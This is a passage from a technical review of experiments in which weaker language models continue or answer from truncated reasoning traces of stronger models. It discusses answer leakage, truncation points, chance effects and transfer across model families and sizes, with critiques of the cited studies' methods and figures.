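In their last experiment, Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the beginnings of stronger models' chains. Qwen3-0.6B continued traces from Qwen3-32B and from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Two ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, continued solutions that Qwen3-235B had written after it finished thinking.

The paper plots the receivers' accuracy against the share of the chain they received but gives no table of values. Accuracy rises with longer prefixes and, according to the text, improves clearly with just 20% of a chain. The proposition does not guarantee this rise when the models differ, so the result is evidence that the beginning of a chain can help another model.

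Bachmann and colleagues claim more than their figure shows. They write that the receivers answered questions they could not solve before, but an average would also rise if a receiver became more reliable on questions it already solved sometimes. They also conclude that the mechanisms behind the gains are "universally shared between models to a strong degree". The curves show that the text helped but not how, and some of the gain, at least from the longer prefixes, could come from answer leakage.

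The first 20% also contains different material in the two halves of the experiment. In a thinking trace, it may be little more than false starts, while in a finished solution it probably includes the right method, because the model had already worked out its approach before writing the solution.

Lu and colleagues found that early prefixes made Llama-8B worse, whereas Qwen3-0.6B improved on AIME. This may be because Llama-8B could solve almost half of its problems alone, so it could lose many more correct answers when a prefix changed its method. Qwen3-0.6B's providers were also much stronger than it was.

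### Early, middle and late cuts

The point of truncation matters more when the model has to answer immediately, because it cannot make up for missing steps. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested this with models that had to answer from part of their own traces. With the first three-quarters of a trace, they still solved more than 90% of the problems they had originally solved. With the first half, they solved about three-quarters of those problems. When given shorter prefixes, the models also solved some problems they had originally gotten wrong, which offset part of the loss.

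Other models lost much more accuracy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removed a third of each trace on school mathematics problems and asked for the answer. Without the last third, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces lost 51% of its accuracy in English and the 32-billion-parameter version lost 27%, but Qwen3-32B lost 86%. Among the models trained on R1's traces, smaller ones depended more on the last third, while larger ones depended more on earlier steps.

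The percentage of a trace that is kept is a poor measure of how much of the reasoning is done. In some traces the answer appears early and the rest is checking, while in others every step is necessary. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing 67.4% of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by only 8.6%.

Token limits can also make late cuts look better than they are. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut the traces of two small models on MATH problems and at first allowed 1,024 more tokens of reasoning from each cut. One of them, Ministral-3 3B, seemed to have breakthroughs partway through its traces, after which it solved the problem reliably. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from prefixes of 16 tokens. The apparent breakthroughs were the points where the rest of the solution became short enough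 to fit within the original limit. Bachmann and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using a much larger limit.

### Choosing the exact spot

Experimenters use several rules for placing a cut. The simplest is to count tokens, as Bachmann and colleagues did, but this can stop a chain in the middle of an equation. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) splits traces at blank lines, and long paragraphs at sentence boundaries next to words such as "So" or "Wait". It joins any piece shorter than 12 words to the one before. Lu and colleagues placed cuts by the provider's cumulative log-probability.

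No one seems to have compared these rules on the same handovers. The closest evidence comes from Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026). In *Reasoning with Sampling*, they tested whether a model's uncertainty marks the places where a chain can branch. They measured how much the entropy (the spread of the model's probabilities) increased from one token to the next. For each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, they took one solution and chose five positions with very large increases and five with very small ones. They then had the same model rewrite the rest of the solution 16 times from each position.

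The uncertain positions produced about 10 different final answers per 16 runs (63%), compared with between 7 and 8 (47%) at the other positions. The exact position of a cut can therefore change the results even when the prefixes are about equally long.

Log-probability cuts tend to fall at uncertain tokens, so it matters whether the cut comes just before or just after the token. Zhou and colleagues cut just before it, so the model made the choice again. The rule that Lu and colleagues used would usually cut just after it, leaving the receiver with a choice that the provider had made but not yet explained. For example, if the uncertain token is "induction", the first method stops at "We can solve this by", while the second would usually stop at "We can solve this by induction".

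### When an unfinished chain is worse than none

In the algebra problem from the first section, the provider found that the smallest number was 24 and then added 4 to get the largest. If we cut the chain at 24 and force an answer, the receiver may copy 24 because it is the most recent result. If we let the receiver continue freely, it could add the 4. A receiver with no prefix would not have 24 to copy and might get 28 directly.

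Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, report very large effects of this kind. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, first without a limit and then with 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens that each model had used. They compared ordinary chains of thought with answers given without written reasoning. The limited runs used AIME problems:

| Model | Token limit | Without reasoning | Truncated chain |
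|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 53% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 47% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 67% | 17% |

Grok was the exception, scoring 83% with a chain of thought at the 10% limit and 97% at the 70% limit. All these percentages are consistent with a set of 30 problems, so 53% and 17% would mean 16 and 5 correct answers.

Su and colleagues conclude that unfinished chains mislead models. But they limited the number of tokens rather than stopping a chain and asking for an answer. A model that reaches its limit mid-thought may never give an answer, and a script would mark that as wrong. Su and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

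There are good reasons to suspect it happened often. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek scored 0% at the 10% limit, but models that can solve many of these problems without written reasoning should get at least a few right if they answer at all. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found the same kind of failure in a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The model returned nothing on 51.2% of the questions because it used up its 16,000 tokens before it finished reasoning.

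When experimenters do ask for an answer, a partial chain looks less harmful. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, stopped Llama-3.1-8B partway through its reasoning and told it to answer in a few words. They checked 100 problems from each of three sets:

| Problem set | No reasoning | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 38 | 37 | 59 |
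| Olympiad | 19 | 22 | 33 |
| Chinese school exams | 24 | 33 | 47 |

Half a chain worked about as well as no chain on the first two sets and perhaps better on the third. Afzal and colleagues write that it also helped slightly on the algebra set, but their figures show it did worse there by one problem.

Even in the 99% column, with almost the whole chain available, only 57 of the 100 Olympiad answers matched those the model gave when it ran without interruption. Some chains had probably hit the experiment's 512-token limit before the model found an answer. The instruction to stop may also have confused the model.

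How the reasoning ends can change the result. In *VERS* (2026), a model worked on each of 387 questions until four forced answers in a row agreed, which typically took about 540 tokens. The agreed answer was correct 39.5% of the time. Closing the thinking block and letting the model write a normal reply from the same text raised accuracy to 49.4%, and letting it think further raised it to about 53%. The model can do some working in a normal reply, which may explain most of the 10-point gain. Two handover experiments could differ by as much just because one requires a bare number and the other allows a normal reply.

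### How much comes from cutting alone?

In the same-model control, the martingale property implies that if a model resumes a random sample of its own chains, including those that were going to fail, its average accuracy should be the same at every cut as with no cut. Any consistent loss must come from the restart, for instance because the experimenter changed the formatting or the token limit. Quoting the prefix in the user's message, as Lu and colleagues did, could cause such a loss.

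The average can stay the same while results on individual problems change a lot. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) cut the traces of seven open models on AIME wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" signaled a new thought, then had each model finish its own trace from every cut. The answers often settled early on problems the model got right, but tended to change from one cut to the next on problems it got wrong.

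This happened even when the models always chose the most likely token. An exact restart should then reproduce the original trace word for word, so something other than random sampling must have caused the difference. Hammoud and colleagues reformatted the prompt at each cut, and small rounding differences in the software can also change which token is most likely.

The most common answer from all the cuts was often better than the answer at the end of the original trace, by up to 13 percentage points on the 2024 problems (4 problems out of 30). Part of the gain may come from extra tokens. Each run could add up to 8,192 tokens, so a resumed trace had more room than the original and could finish where the original had run out.

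Bulut controlled for this by comparing each continuation with a fresh attempt that had as many tokens as the prefix and continuation together. In the nine cases where the token counts matched exactly, all from Ministral-3 3B, continuing the model's own prefix always beat starting again, typically by 31 points. But with a larger token limit, fresh attempts usually became reliable too. Bulut also looked for prefixes longer than 16 tokens that made the model reliable and beat fresh attempts of the same total length by at least 50 points, and found only three cases across 178 combinations of problem and model. In two of the three, fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens were already reliable. For these two models, a good prefix mostly saved tokens and rarely made an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable.

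Chance also plays a large part. Bulut took 148 cases in which a model had succeeded on one, two or three of four attempts and ran four more attempts on each. Across all eight attempts, the model succeeded three to five times in 55 of the cases.

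## What the second model takes from the prefix

After a handover, the receiver may have copied a number from the text, finished a calculation or solved the problem by itself, and its accuracy doesn't show which. Cheng and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish these possibilities.

They used three providers and four weaker receivers, all open reasoning models, which gave twelve pairs. Each provider wrote one trace per problem. Cheng and colleagues divided the trace into ten segments of about equal length and gave each receiver no prefix, then the first segment, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. At every stage they tested both forced answers and free continuation. These are the models' solo accuracies, in percent:

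| Model | Role | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Provider | 84.4 | 81.2 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Provider | 70.0 | 75.6 | 90.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Provider | 76.7 | 83.2 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Receiver | 45.6 | 63.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Receiver | 15.6 | 40.7 | 8.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Receiver | 36.7 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Receiver | 40.0 | 63.4 | 10.2 |

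Given the whole trace, the receivers nearly matched their providers. The average gap over all pairs and both kinds of test was 0.17 points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. A rough check suggested that some of the ZebraLogic gap came from answers in the wrong format. But a complete trace usually states the answer, so the shorter prefixes are more informative.

### Three kinds of answer

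An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is almost never right, and a script can search a trace for the correct number.

MMLU-Pro (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) has multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas, from physics to law, each answered with one letter. Most questions (83%) have ten options and the rest have fewer, so a random guess is right about 11% of the time. A model that knows the relevant fact may not need to reason at all.

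ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles about a row of houses. The model has to fill in a grid with each resident's name, drink, hobby and so on, and gets credit only if every cell is right. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give an example with three houses and three attributes, so the answer has nine cells. The six clues are:

- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
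- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbor on the left and is not in the second house, so Eric and his milk must be in the third. That puts the cook in the second house. A trace that stops here already contains three of the answer's nine cells. Arnold must then be in the second house with his water, which leaves the first for Peter and the tea. Photography goes to the third house and gardening to the first. An AIME trace can also contain useful intermediate results, but they are seldom part of the answer itself.

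### Copying a stated answer

When the receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, their accuracy depended almost entirely on the prefix. With Qwen3-4B as the provider, the four receivers had nearly the same accuracy at every prefix length, even though their solo scores ranged from 16% to 46%.

Cheng and colleagues compared these curves with answer leakage, which they defined as beginning at the first segment that contains the correct answer. For each run in which the provider answered correctly and the receiver did so from at least one prefix, they recorded the shortest prefix from which the receiver succeeded. On AIME, 94.5% of these prefixes ended at or after the point of leakage.

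They conclude that the receivers were mostly extracting an answer already in the text. The timing is consistent with this, but the working is usually also complete by the time the answer appears in a trace, so a receiver might be using the last few numbers rather than copying the result. An experimenter can separate these possibilities by removing the answer and leaving the rest of the trace.

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) masked parts of reasoning traces and forced models to answer from what remained, although each model read its own traces, not another model's. On AIME 2025 problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.3% with its complete traces and 73.3% with every occurrence of the correct answer masked. It scored 4% without any trace and zero with all the digits masked. This model could usually work out the missing answer from the other numbers.

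Smaller models seem to rely much more on the stated answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, combined correct and incorrect reasoning with correct and incorrect final lines on school arithmetic problems. The reasoning came from the benchmark's worked solutions, so the models were reading text they had not written. Their accuracies were:

| Reasoning | Final line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
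|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Models did almost as well with bad reasoning as with good when the prefix's final line was correct, and they usually answered wrongly when that line was wrong, even if the reasoning was good. In a similar test with correct reasoning and a wrong final line, the larger Qwen2.5-32B still got 94% right. Cheng and colleagues' receivers had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so copying the answer from the prefix is a plausible explanation for their AIME results. Masking the answers in those prefixes would show how much of the success depended on copying.

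Leakage can also happen early. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on reasoning written without access to the answer stated the correct answer in the first fifth of about 36% of their MATH-500 traces. If the solutions in Lu and colleagues' experiment were similar, even some of their 25% prefixes contained the answer.

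Searching for a number can produce false matches. If the answer is 7, a 7 may appear as a coefficient long before the provider has solved anything. This makes leakage look earlier than it was, so the 94.5% is probably a little too high, and any count of successes before leakage is probably a little too low.

### Building on unfinished work

Free continuation gave nearly the opposite result. On AIME, 88.11% of first successes came before leakage, so copying cannot explain them.

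To find out what had helped, Cheng and colleagues picked cases in which a receiver failed without a prefix and then succeeded from one that did not contain the answer. There were 494 of these. A separate DeepSeek model read the first successful prefix in each case and classified its main contribution:

| Main contribution | Prefixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A useful approach | 235 | 47.57% |
| Concrete intermediate results | 234 | 47.37% |
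| Mixed or unclear | 25 | 5.06% |

One of the "approach" prefixes is about a game in which players remove one or four tokens at a time. It defines a losing position and explains how to find the losing positions, but does not work any out. One of the "results" prefixes is about three numbers that add up to 300. It turns a long expression in *a*, *b* and *c* into

100(*ab* + *bc* + *ca*) − *abc* = 2,000,000

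which the receiver can use directly.

The even split is uncertain, because Cheng and colleagues agreed with only 42 of the 50 labels they checked by hand. They treat the labels as rough descriptions. At that 16% error rate, about 79 of the 494 labels would be wrong. If all 79 were results mislabeled as approaches, the true split would be about 313 results to 156 approaches, or two to one. Many of the 494 prefixes must also come from the same traces, since the AIME scores fit a set of 90 problems and three providers can have written only 270 traces for those.

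A more basic limitation is that the labels describe the text, not how the receiver uses it. A prefix with an intermediate result normally also contains the approach that led to it, and the receiver may have needed only the approach, or neither.

### One problem in ten segments

An AIME problem from 2025 asks for the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. Chen and colleagues print a complete trace for it from GPT-OSS-120B. Divided into tenths by length, it goes roughly like this:

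| Segment | What the trace adds | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7, so *b* + 7 must divide 9*b* + 7 | Find a way to solve this |
| 3 | 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56 | See that *b* + 7 must divide 56 |
| 4 | *b* + 7 divides 56 | List the divisors above 16, subtract 7 from each and add |
| 5 | *b* + 7 is 28 or 56, so *b* is 21 or 49 | Add 21 and 49 |
| 6 | 21 + 49 = 70 | Nothing |
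| 7–10 | Checks of both bases, with 70 repeated several times | Nothing |

The last column describes the mathematics, not a measured result. A receiver forced to answer after segment 4 would have to find both bases and add them before writing a digit. After segment 5, it would need only one addition, which many models can do without written steps. A correct forced answer at that point would count as a success before leakage, even though the prefix already contained nearly all the work. A receiver allowed to continue freely could finish from segment 2 if it can do some algebra.

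Cheng and colleagues report results for an AIME problem whose trace first states the answer in the seventh segment. When forced to answer, no receiver was right before that point, and receivers often switched to the right answer together. When allowed to continue freely, several were right earlier, each from a different prefix. This pattern is also the basis for their idea of stopping the provider once several receivers agree.

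The problem about bases also appears among their 494 cases, with GPT-OSS-20B as the provider and R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the receiver. The receiver failed without a prefix but succeeded after an opening that says only that the numbers are in base *b* and starts to discuss which digits are allowed. The labeling model put this case under "mixed or unclear". That opening offers almost nothing to build on, so the receiver may just have been luckier the second time.

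### What the receiver already knows

On MMLU-Pro, the receivers' scores differed even when they had no prefix and had to answer immediately. The stronger receivers mostly stayed ahead as the prefixes got longer, and the scores converged only near the end of the trace. Since all the receivers got the same text, the early differences must come from what they learned in training or from how they choose between options.

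Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between subjects in larger models. Three models that had to answer without any trace scored between 36% and 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions on which guessing would score 25%. The same models scored between 0% and 4% on AIME 2025.

Cheng and colleagues also report that 64.4% of forced first successes on MMLU-Pro came before the trace stated the answer. This is weaker evidence of knowledge than the curves, which show accuracy at each prefix and do not depend on the best of several tries. A receiver that guessed randomly among ten options, independently at each of ten prefixes, would be right at least once about 65% of the time. Real models tend to repeat the same guess for the same question, so chance should matter less for them, but it still inflates the figure.

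A receiver's own knowledge probably matters less once the trace is complete. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) swapped traces between models on questions that people answer differently. They attribute 99% of the variation in accuracy to the content of the trace. The receiving model's own leanings mainly affected how it ranked the options, and accounted for over 80% of the variation in that ranking. The trace's influence on accuracy grew steadily as the reasoning went on, which fits the way the MMLU-Pro curves converge.

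### Assembling a partial answer

ZebraLogic falls between the other two benchmarks. Without a prefix, all four receivers did badly when they had to answer immediately. Their curves separated only once the prefixes contained useful information, so the receivers apparently differed in how well they could use an incomplete grid.

Leakage of the complete answer is a poor measure here because the judging model counted it only when the trace stated the whole grid in one continuous passage, which may not happen until the provider sums up. 40.1% of forced first successes and 77.1% of free ones came before leakage. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured the share of correct cells the trace had stated by each first success, which averaged 82.8% for forced answers and 37.7% for free continuation.

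In the nine-cell puzzle above, 82.8% would be seven or eight cells. The receiver can usually fill the remaining gaps by elimination, since each name, drink and hobby occurs only once. It also writes the grid one cell at a time, so it can use earlier cells to choose later ones. A forced answer is therefore not quite as strict a test on ZebraLogic as on AIME, where the receiver must give a single number. The 37.7% would be three or four cells, about what is filled after placing Eric, his milk and the cook. The receiver would still have to work through the other clues.

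These averages suggest that receivers can fill in much of a partial grid themselves when they have room to reason. But Qwen3-1.7B solves 62% of the puzzles without a prefix, and the paper does not make clear whether the average includes such successes. If a quarter of the first successes came from receivers that had seen no cells, the others would have seen about 50% of the cells on average instead of 37.7%.

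### Luck

The same uncertainty affects the 88.11% on AIME. The four receivers solve an average of 34% of the AIME problems alone. If Cheng and colleagues counted these as successes before leakage, a large part of the 88.11% is not due to the provider. They could resolve this uncertainty by excluding every problem that the receiver solves without a prefix, as they did for the 494 cases.

Even then, some receivers would succeed by chance, because each receiver got a new vote of five answers at every prefix. Suppose a receiver solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, whatever the prefix. It has about a 6% chance of getting at least three of five right. If the trace states the answer in the seventh segment, the receiver gets six votes before then, and the chance that at least one is correct rises to 30%. For a receiver that is right on 30% of its attempts, that chance is 66%.

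Two correct answers out of five can also win the vote if the other three differ from one another, so these estimates are somewhat low. Such a receiver would probably also fail the single vote without a prefix. It would then be among the 494 cases, and the labeling model would look for something helpful in a prefix that had made no difference.

Lin and colleagues use a standard measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. This share cannot fall as *k* increases. When the first success over a series of prefixes is recorded, the share of problems solved also cannot fall as more prefixes are tried, but in this case the prefix changes between attempts.

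The best control would be to give each receiver the same number of votes with no prefix and count how often it succeeds at least once. Only successes beyond that number would be evidence that the prefix helped. Estimating the potential of each first successful prefix would also show whether the success persists.

Luck cannot explain everything, though. Accuracy at fixed prefixes generally rose with prefix length, and random variation would not produce a steady rise. Luck also doesn't weaken the result for forced answers on AIME, because lucky guesses would move first successes to earlier prefixes, and almost none came before leakage.

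### Ignoring the prefix

A receiver that is free to continue can also ignore the provider's work and start again. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, OLMo-3.1-32B solved 28% of AIME 2025 problems and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46% when they were given no trace and could write freely, but both scored zero when they had to answer immediately. If we gave these models a useless prefix and let them continue, we might easily credit the prefix for problems they solved on their own.

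There is good evidence that models do not generally ignore text in their thinking. In the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, models almost always included an expected item when they wrote a list. After a hint to leave it out appeared in their thinking, two Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time. But such a hint works like an instruction, and a model could obey it while ignoring half a page of another model's algebra.

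An experimenter could test whether the prefix's content matters by replacing it with a prefix of the same length from a different problem. If the second model did just as well, the original content would not have mattered. If it did worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because the wrong prefix could hurt performance instead of merely failing to help.

Changing one number in the original prefix would be more revealing. In the problem about bases, suppose we replace 56 with 64 in the third segment and cut the trace there. The divisors of 64 above 16 are 32 and 64, which give bases of 25 and 57 and a sum of 82. A receiver that answers 82 must have used the altered equation. An answer of 70 could mean that the receiver ignored the prefix or that it noticed the error and corrected it.

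## How model family, size and writing style affect transfer

Lu and colleagues tested four pairs of models and Cheng and colleagues tested twelve, too few to separate the effect of family from the effect of ability. With the Gemma and Llama pairs, continuing within the same family scored about 2 points higher at the early cuts and no higher at the last. Newer studies cover many more models, but most give the receiving model a complete or shortened chain of thought instead of an unfinished one.

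### Sixty-four pairs on medical questions

*CoT-X* (2025) has the largest set of model pairs. It uses four models from DeepSeek's R1 line and four from Qwen3, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote reasoning for 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. Each model then answered the questions using every model's reasoning, including its own, which gives 64 pairs. The questions have five options, so a random guess is right 20% of the time.

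The providers' traces often had thousands of tokens. The receivers got shortened versions with between 64 and 1,024 tokens, then chose an option. Since the provider had already finished its trace, the experiment tests whether a model can reuse another model's reasoning, which is easier than continuing it.

*CoT-X* reports stronger transfer within model families than between them, both on the original questions and on Chinese and English translations. Qwen3 models did better with DeepSeek's reasoning than DeepSeek models did with Qwen3's.

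Unequal ability alone could produce this asymmetry, even if neither model had trouble with the other's style. On the Japanese questions, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 23.2% with its own reasoning, and Qwen3-8B scored over 40 points more. Suppose one model scores 65% alone and another 23%, and a pair's accuracy is 70% of the receiver's score plus 30% of the provider's. The strong receiver then gets 52% with the weak model's reasoning, while the weak receiver gets 36% with the strong model's.

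Averaging the two directions cancels out differences in ability. In the example, the two mixed pairs average 44%, the same as the two models average with their own reasoning. A true family effect would make the same-family average higher than the cross-family one. The text of *CoT-X* doesn't give these averages. A fair comparison would also leave out the eight pairs in which a model reads its own trace, which are a quarter of the same-family pairs.

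The two families are also related. DeepSeek made its R1 models of these four sizes by training Qwen2.5 models on traces from the full R1, so both families derive from the Qwen team's models and have very similar tokenizers. Any family effect here more likely comes from the later training than from tokenization.

### Cutting by position or by content

*CoT-X* compares two ways of shortening a trace. Truncation keeps only the tokens that come before a set limit. The other method splits the trace into segments and scores each one for depth of reasoning, medical content, links to other segments and closeness to the conclusion. It keeps the highest-scoring segments that fit within the limit, and Qwen3-32B turns them into connected text.

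With a limit of 64 tokens, the receivers' accuracy averaged 0.52 with the selected content and 0.37 with plain truncation. The gap narrowed as the limit rose, and accuracy leveled off at around 512 tokens.

The median trace from the largest DeepSeek model has about 3,000 tokens, so the first 64 are about 2% of it. They may do little more than restate the patient's symptoms, because cutting by position keeps whatever the provider wrote first, whether or not it helps.

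However, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of choosing good reasoning. At 64 tokens, the selection method is designed to keep the conclusion, so a receiver may simply copy the answer. Qwen3-32B, which condensed the reasoning, scores 80.4% on these questions on its own and may also have corrected weaker models' mistakes. A useful control would be to give the receiver the last 64 tokens of each trace, which usually state the conclusion too. If they worked as well as the summary, the choice of reasoning would have contributed nothing.

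*CoT-X* also does not test the receivers without any reasoning, so we can't tell whether the first 64 tokens helped them at all. The selection method would not work for a real handover because it needs the finished trace.

### One family in five sizes

Khalafyan (2025), in *Better Thinking or a Bigger Model?*, avoided differences between families by using only Qwen3 models. The five sizes share a tokenizer and a training recipe. Each model wrote a trace for 448 four-option science questions from GPQA. Every model then received every complete trace and had to answer with a single letter. These are the accuracies in percent:

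| Provider | 0.6B receiver | 1.7B receiver | 4B receiver | 8B receiver | 14B receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 14.06 | 16.52 | 19.64 | 19.87 | 20.54 |
| 1.7B | 22.10 | 27.23 | 29.46 | 32.37 | 33.71 |
| 4B | 34.15 | 34.60 | 40.85 | 41.07 | 41.96 |
| 8B | 42.19 | 43.08 | 43.97 | 46.65 | 51.79 |
| 14B | 54.24 | 54.69 | 55.58 | 58.71 | 59.15 |

The provider affected accuracy much more than the receiver did. Replacing the smallest provider with the largest raised average accuracy from 18.1% to 56.5%, while the same change of receiver raised it from 33.3% to 41.4%. With the 14B model's traces, the 0.6B model answered only 22 fewer questions correctly than the 14B model did.

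Khalafyan gives an uncertainty of about 0.06 points for these figures, which is far too small for a test of 448 questions. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, so many of the differences between neighboring cells could be due to chance.

A small model could do well here by copying the trace's conclusion. If every receiver had only copied, the five numbers in each row would be identical. They vary by 5 to 12 points, so larger receivers did add something, but the table mostly reflects how often each provider was right. It is therefore weak evidence of whether the 0.6B model could have finished the 14B model's reasoning from the middle.

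All five receivers scored below 25% with the 0.6B model's traces, which is worse than guessing. Wrong conclusions in the traces may explain part of this. Some traces may also have reached the 32,768-token limit without a conclusion, since they averaged 14,566 tokens, compared with 4,639 for the 14B model's. A receiver that doesn't reply with a valid letter also scores worse than chance. Khalafyan did not test the receivers without a trace, so we don't know how many more questions they got wrong because of the bad traces.

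### When the receiver matters more

In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion with four providers and seven receivers from several families. They measured the share of questions a receiver had failed alone that it got right after reading a provider's trace. On school arithmetic, this share ranged from 49% to 99% across receivers, but only from 67% to 73% across providers.

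The results probably differ mainly because the studies chose their questions differently. Aggarwal and colleagues used only questions that all four providers had answered correctly, while Khalafyan kept every question. Using only those questions removes the largest difference between good and bad providers, which is how often they are wrong. The two results are compatible if the provider's accuracy matters most overall and the receiver matters most when the provider is right.

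Some of the differences between receivers are doubtful, however. On its own, Gemma-3-12B answered only 50 of 757 school science questions correctly (7%), far below the 25% expected from guessing. With a trace, it fixed 95% of its mistakes. It had probably been giving its answers in the wrong format, and may have picked up the right one from the trace.

The arithmetic figures also conflict. Falcon3-10B failed 688 questions on its own and still got about half of them wrong after reading correct traces. That leaves about 350 disagreements with the providers, more than a quarter of the full set of 1,319 questions. Yet the same paper reports that Falcon3-10B agreed with the providers on 97% of that set. The two tests must have differed; perhaps only one included the provider's final answer.

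### How transfer utility works

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, also restricted their main analysis to correct traces, but tested continuation from partial prefixes. They collected 84,396 traces, one from each of 12 open reasoning models on each of 7,033 problems: 5,000 from MATH, 448 from GPQA and 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

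The receivers were two small chat models, Phi-3-Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-1B. Roytburg and colleagues placed a prefix of the trace at the start of the receiver's reply and let the receiver write up to 1,024 more tokens. If it gave no recognizable answer, they forced one. They repeated this, lengthening the prefix by three sentences each time.

From these results, they calculated two scores for each provider. First-order transfer utility is the receivers' average accuracy over all prefix lengths. If μ(*x*) is the accuracy from prefixes containing *x* percent of the sentences, and there are *n* prefix lengths, then

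first-order utility = (μ(*x*₁) + μ(*x*₂) + … + μ(*x*ₙ)) / *n*

Second-order transfer utility depends on where the receiver first succeeds. Let *h*(*x*) be the share of traces for which the first success comes at *x* percent, leaving out traces from which the receiver never succeeds. Then

second-order utility = −[*h*(*x*₁) log *h*(*x*₁) + … + *h*(*x*ₙ) log *h*(*x*ₙ)] / log *n*

This is the entropy of the first successes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is 0 if they all come at the same prefix length and 1 if they are spread evenly. Roytburg and colleagues used 50 prefix lengths and averaged both scores over the two receivers.

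Here is an invented example with one receiver, four traces and five prefix lengths, where 1 means a correct answer:

| Trace | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

First-order utility is (0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.45. A quarter of the first successes come at 40%, a quarter at 60% and half at 100%, so second-order utility is

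−(0.25 log 0.25 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.5 log 0.5) / log 5 = 0.65

A provider that stated the answer in its first sentence would score close to 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. Roytburg and colleagues introduced the second measure partly to detect such cases.

They interpret a high second-order score as a sign that a trace releases useful information steadily, but in the example every trace takes the receiver from failure to success in one jump. The score is fairly high only because the jumps come at different places in different traces.

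Second-order utility also tends to fall as traces get longer, with a strong correlation of −0.91. Luck may contribute, because longer traces have more cuts and so more early lucky answers, which bunch together and lower the score. Lucky answers should be common on GPQA and the LSAT, where Phi-3-Mini alone scored only 27% and 20%.

### Which providers helped weak models most

The table lists the providers by overall rank on first-order utility, highest first. All figures are percentages, and the last column leaves out prefixes that already contained the answer.

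| Provider | Own accuracy | MATH | GPQA | LSAT | MATH without leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 60.0 | 67.1 | 56.5 | 43.1 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 57.7 | 67.4 | 55.9 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 54.9 | 63.3 | 52.6 | 50.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 50.3 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 43.0 | 56.0 | 44.9 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 41.6 | 52.7 | 49.1 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 39.1 | 50.1 | 46.0 | 37.4 |
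| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 44.6 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 35.9 | 50.9 | 44.0 | 32.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68 | 40.6 | 47.3 | 41.9 | 42.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 34.7 | 50.3 | 44.1 | 29.9 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 34.2 | 50.5 | 40.6 | 34.6 |

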